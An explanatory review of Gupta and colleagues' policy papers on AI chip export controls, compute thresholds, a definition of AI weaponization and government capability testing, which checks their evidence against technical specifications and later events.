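As a remedy, Fan and colleagues trained eight extra input tokens that move a model's attention closer to the pattern it shows on open questions, without changing the model itself. Across five models and seven benchmarks, 27 of the 35 scores rose, five fell and three stayed the same. Most changes were small, and one model lost 2.7 points on a test of visual hallucinations, so the method needs checking on each model before use.

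## What does Gupta argue about AI policy, and does the evidence support it?

Gupta argues that governments should judge AI systems by testing what they can do rather than by measuring the computing power behind them. His evidence is fairly strong for military image recognition, where small models on cheap chips can be useful. It is weaker for tasks such as hacking, where large general models have produced the most striking results. His claim that controls on chip exports are futile is also too strong. Chinese companies have worked around the controls, but he has not shown that the controls did them little harm.

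Gupta developed these views at BRSL and Berkeley's other policy centers. In 2024, SatSummit listed him as a fellow of the AI Policy Hub, which trains graduate students in policy research. Andrew Reddie, BRSL's founder and a research professor of public policy, co-wrote all five works discussed here, and Leah Walker of BRSL co-wrote three. Janet Napolitano, a former U.S. secretary of homeland security who founded the Center for Security in Politics, co-wrote one.

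### From extending chip controls to calling them futile

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Its limits on processing speed and on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips closely matched the specifications of NVIDIA's A100, a widely used AI chip. Gupta and Reddie (2023) supported this policy in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*. They thought it gave the United States a "moat" and that China's investments in its own advanced chips would take at least a decade to pay off.

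They worried that the rule missed some specialized AI chips, which perform only the few operations that machine learning needs and can do them more efficiently than a graphics processor. Cerebras makes one from an entire silicon wafer, so data rarely has to leave the chip and a limit on outside connections matters little. Such a chip suits convolutional networks, an older design still common in image recognition, which do many calculations on each piece of data they load. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both the speed and data-exchange limits, so a powerful chip with slow outside connections could escape. The article wrongly presents the two limits as alternatives.

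Gupta and Reddie wanted Commerce to set separate limits for different kinds of AI work, using results from MLPerf, an industry series of speed tests. Companies would have to submit competitive results before they could get an export license. The article recommends new limits every two years in one passage and yearly changes in another. Commerce tightened its rule the next month, and the new version covered wafer-sized chips.

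By November 2024 Gupta no longer believed that better limits would work. In *Whack-a-Chip*, he and his colleagues argued that improved software was making weaker chips good enough. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model Tencent had just released. Tencent said it had trained the model on NVIDIA's H20, a chip designed to stay within the American limits. Its engineers used a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only part of the network for each piece of text. They also stored many numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 to save memory, and used a Microsoft software library to spread the model across many chips.

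The team then tried to work out from Tencent's public code alone which chips the company used:

1. The code relied on a communication library that works only with NVIDIA chips, which ruled out AMD.
2. It used a number format called bfloat16, which NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere generation, so older chips were out.
3. It let chips share memory directly across a network. NVIDIA reserves this feature for data-center products, which excluded consumer graphics cards.

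The code is not enough to narrow the list further because it fits the permitted H20 but also the restricted A100 and H100. The paper's central claim therefore depends on Tencent's own statement about which chip it used. Tencent had a reason to name a legal chip, but it had openly named the A100 for an earlier model, which makes its statement more credible.

*Whack-a-Chip* also understates how much weaker the H20 is. It puts the chip at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but by NVIDIA's specifications the H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H100's 989 trillion. The H20 has more memory, 96 gigabytes against the H100's usual 80, which helps with large models. Even so, a company could need up to seven times as many H20s as H100s to do the same training in the same time. The controls may therefore have raised Tencent's costs considerably without stopping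 it from building the model.

Chinese companies also gained access to restricted chips by stockpiling them before new rules took effect, buying them through intermediaries and renting them remotely. Gupta and colleagues expected stricter limits to fail as well, because manufacturers would design new chips just below the limits and China's own chips would improve. They thought China's biggest difficulty would be writing good software for its own chips.

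Gupta changed his mind between 2023 and 2024, but he kept one recommendation, that tests be tied to specific uses of AI. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would identify uses that threaten public safety, then train models for those uses on restricted hardware to estimate what Chinese developers could achieve.

### Have the chip controls failed?

The debate over whether export controls are futile intensified in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model that it had trained efficiently. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) came close to Gupta's position and suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to work more efficiently. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) rejected that reading as shortsighted.

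The most important counterargument, from an analysis in Just Security, is that greater efficiency makes access to large amounts of computing power more valuable. American laboratories can use the same methods on more and better chips. Some of Tencent's methods came from American companies, including bfloat16 from Google. *Whack-a-Chip* shows that Tencent built a strong model under the controls, but not what it would have built without them.

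Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is among the best-informed defenders of the controls. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he discussed signs that they are working and why Huawei cannot catch up with NVIDIA. He also has a stake in the question. According to CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, he worked on technology at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, when the government introduced and tightened the controls.

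Events in 2026 partly support both sides. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which within a day displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a prominent coding leaderboard. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes this as a first for a Chinese model. The result supports Gupta's view that the controls cannot keep Chinese companies away from the frontier. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so it doesn't show that small models can make large amounts of hardware unnecessary.

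The controls probably slow Chinese companies without stopping them. A company limited to weaker chips needs more of them, but Tencent and Moonshot have still produced strong models.

### The case against compute thresholds

Gupta also objects to using the amount of computing used in training to decide which AI models need regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue that such limits are inconsistent, that training keeps getting more efficient, and that a small model with the right data can outperform a large one.

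Their main example is RefCOCO, a test in which a model must outline the object that a phrase describes. The score is the average of this ratio, expressed here as a percentage:

intersection over union = area shared by the two outlines / total area covered by either

UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, and Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. The difference is 8.3 points, though a caption in the paper gives 9.4. UniLSeg was built for outlining objects, while PaliGemma is a more general model that works with images and text. The comparison shows that specialization can matter more than size on a narrow task, but not that small models can match large ones on a broad range of tasks or on dangerous tasks.

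The paper's evidence on efficiency has flaws. Gupta and colleagues report that image classifiers' accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.4% in less than a year, while the operations they needed fell by 42%, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. Those operation counts are for processing a single image, whereas the legal thresholds count every operation in training. They also credit another method with cutting training operations by 200%, which is impossible because a count can't fall by more than 100%. The broader point is sound, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable systems.

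Gupta and colleagues want regulators to consider data as well as models. For a standard language model, a compute threshold already reflects the amount of data:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of a word. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the same figure the paper lists. The formula doesn't account for the content of the data. Gupta and colleagues point out that even an enormous model trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons.

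They therefore propose removing dangerous material from training data and applying existing laws on personal information, classified documents and child sexual abuse material. Their own analysis shows that this approach is limited, because many models can search new documents after training and some can combine harmless facts into sensitive information. They also accept that they would need to revise their argument if models learned to reason without memorizing data, or if developers found ways to train them on far less data.

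### Defining AI weaponization

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie also argue that U.S. officials never defined the harm their controls were meant to prevent, so they could loosen the controls without showing that the danger had fallen. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into tiers for access to AI chips. Within four months the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 it allowed sales of NVIDIA's powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

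Gupta and Reddie would define AI weaponization by intent and capability. A system counts as weaponized if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict. It also counts if it is immediately capable of these things or materially helps someone to do them, whatever its developer intended. Under this definition, a model that can write working attacks on previously unknown software flaws is weaponized, but a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets is not.

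This definition is hard to apply, as some of Gupta's own work shows. *Whack-a-Chip* observes that a model for finding illegal fishing boats can identify military vessels equally well. If that takes little retraining, models built on his xView3 dataset might count as weaponized.

One of the paper's examples of a small but dangerous system is Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset of 608 images, mostly of American destroyers, with labels on their radars and missile launchers. BRSL researchers found it online in August 2023. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024), Gupta, Walker and colleagues trained a common object detector on the dataset, then tested the detector on the dataset's own test images and on computer-generated views of a destroyer. The table reports average precision, which combines precision and recall in one score.

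| Test images | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 0.926 | not given | not given |
| Computer-generated, all angles | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Computer-generated, from the side | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Computer-generated, from near overhead | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

The detector missed about three-quarters of the components in the new scene, and the team concluded that no military was likely to field it. They thought a small number of real images could turn it into a powerful detector, but did not test this. They could not establish who made the dataset and suggested it might have been a university researcher, a navy scientist or even a student looking for a job. *The LLM Mirage* omits this uncertainty and presents Zhousidun as the basis of a model designed to target ships.

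In a better example from the same paper, the Ukrainian military has deployed small models on drones at scale. The models run on processors about 14 times less powerful than an H200.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

To put the definition into practice, Gupta and Reddie propose benchmarks that government testers would keep updating. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would design tests of dangerous abilities, such as writing working software attacks or recognizing military targets in poor conditions. Chip makers seeking export licenses would provide hardware for testing, and owners of large datasets would provide samples. Academics and other trusted researchers would then build the best systems they could. This would let the government estimate a foreign military's capabilities without having access to that military's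 secret systems.

The results would also determine the limits on chip exports. If a cluster of mid-range chips proved sufficient for finding software flaws automatically, Commerce would have to change its limits immediately. This is hard to reconcile with *Whack-a-Chip*, which argues that lower limits would be expensive and still fail. The approach would be especially hard to apply to image recognition. The Berkeley team trained its Zhousidun detector on ten NVIDIA P100s, chips released in 2016, so limits strict enough to prevent such a system would cover a huge range of ordinary hardware.

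Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers could tailor their systems to the tests and that a central testing body could become a bottleneck. They want that body to be independent of the companies it assesses, and they want outside researchers and civil society to help run it. Testing also has a timing problem, because a regulator can apply a compute threshold before training starts but can test a model's abilities only once some version of it exists.

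### Can small models match large ones on dangerous tasks?

The answer depends on the task. Small models are often good enough for recognizing objects, as the Ukrainian drones show. *The LLM Mirage* also cites research in which scientists repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them missing from official watchlists. This shows that a specialized model can be dangerous, although proposing a compound is much easier than making and using it.

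The most striking recent example in cybersecurity is a large general model, Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, the company said that only the most skilled humans were better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. None of Gupta's papers includes a small model with comparable abilities.

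Gupta and Reddie partly answer this by stating that they "do not claim that compute is irrelevant", only that it is an unstable substitute for defining and testing weaponization. Their definition would also cover a model like Mythos, and their tests should detect its abilities. But they describe specialized systems, not frontier language models, as the most consequential uses of AI in conflict between major powers, and a general model with Mythos's skills makes that ranking doubtful. A government worried about both kinds of system could use compute thresholds to decide which large models to examine first, and test small military models separately.

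### Open software and open-weight models

Gupta has been more explicit about controls on AI software in general than about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Whack-a-Chip*, he and his co-authors wrote that the United States was unlikely to control the spread of AI software and should not try. Their first reason was that such software has both military and civilian uses, so a ban aimed at military ship detection would also hamper the fight against illegal fishing. Their second was free speech. They cited *Bernstein v. United States*, in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated computer code as protected expression.

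The legal argument is weaker than they suggest. The court ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected, but it withdrew the opinion months later to rehear the case and never replaced it. Model weights are also numbers that a computer produces in training rather than instructions that a programmer writes, and it is unsettled whether courts would treat them as speech.

The prediction did not hold for long either. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule, issued two months after the paper, covered exports of some trained models as well as chips. On June 12, 2026, the government put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls, which it later lifted. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed* describes these controls as the first on a frontier model itself.

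The episode gives some support to Gupta's view that such controls are unwise. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which argues against restricting open models, reports that both Anthropic models went offline worldwide for 18 days and that this helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight alternatives.

None of the five works proposes restricting open-weight models, and Gupta's methods benefit from openness. He and his colleagues could study Tencent's training only because the company had published its code, and they recommend that the government monitor such releases closely. They also published the code and weights of their own Zhousidun detector.

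Others see more danger in open release. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 and similar Chinese models have alarmed national security officials because they have sophisticated coding abilities and lack guardrails. According to the earlier Just Security analysis, Chinese open models could contain censorship or deliberately planted security flaws. Gupta's proposed tests could help find such problems, since anyone can download and examine the models. But no government can recall a model once people have copied it, so tests for the most dangerous abilities would have to come before release.
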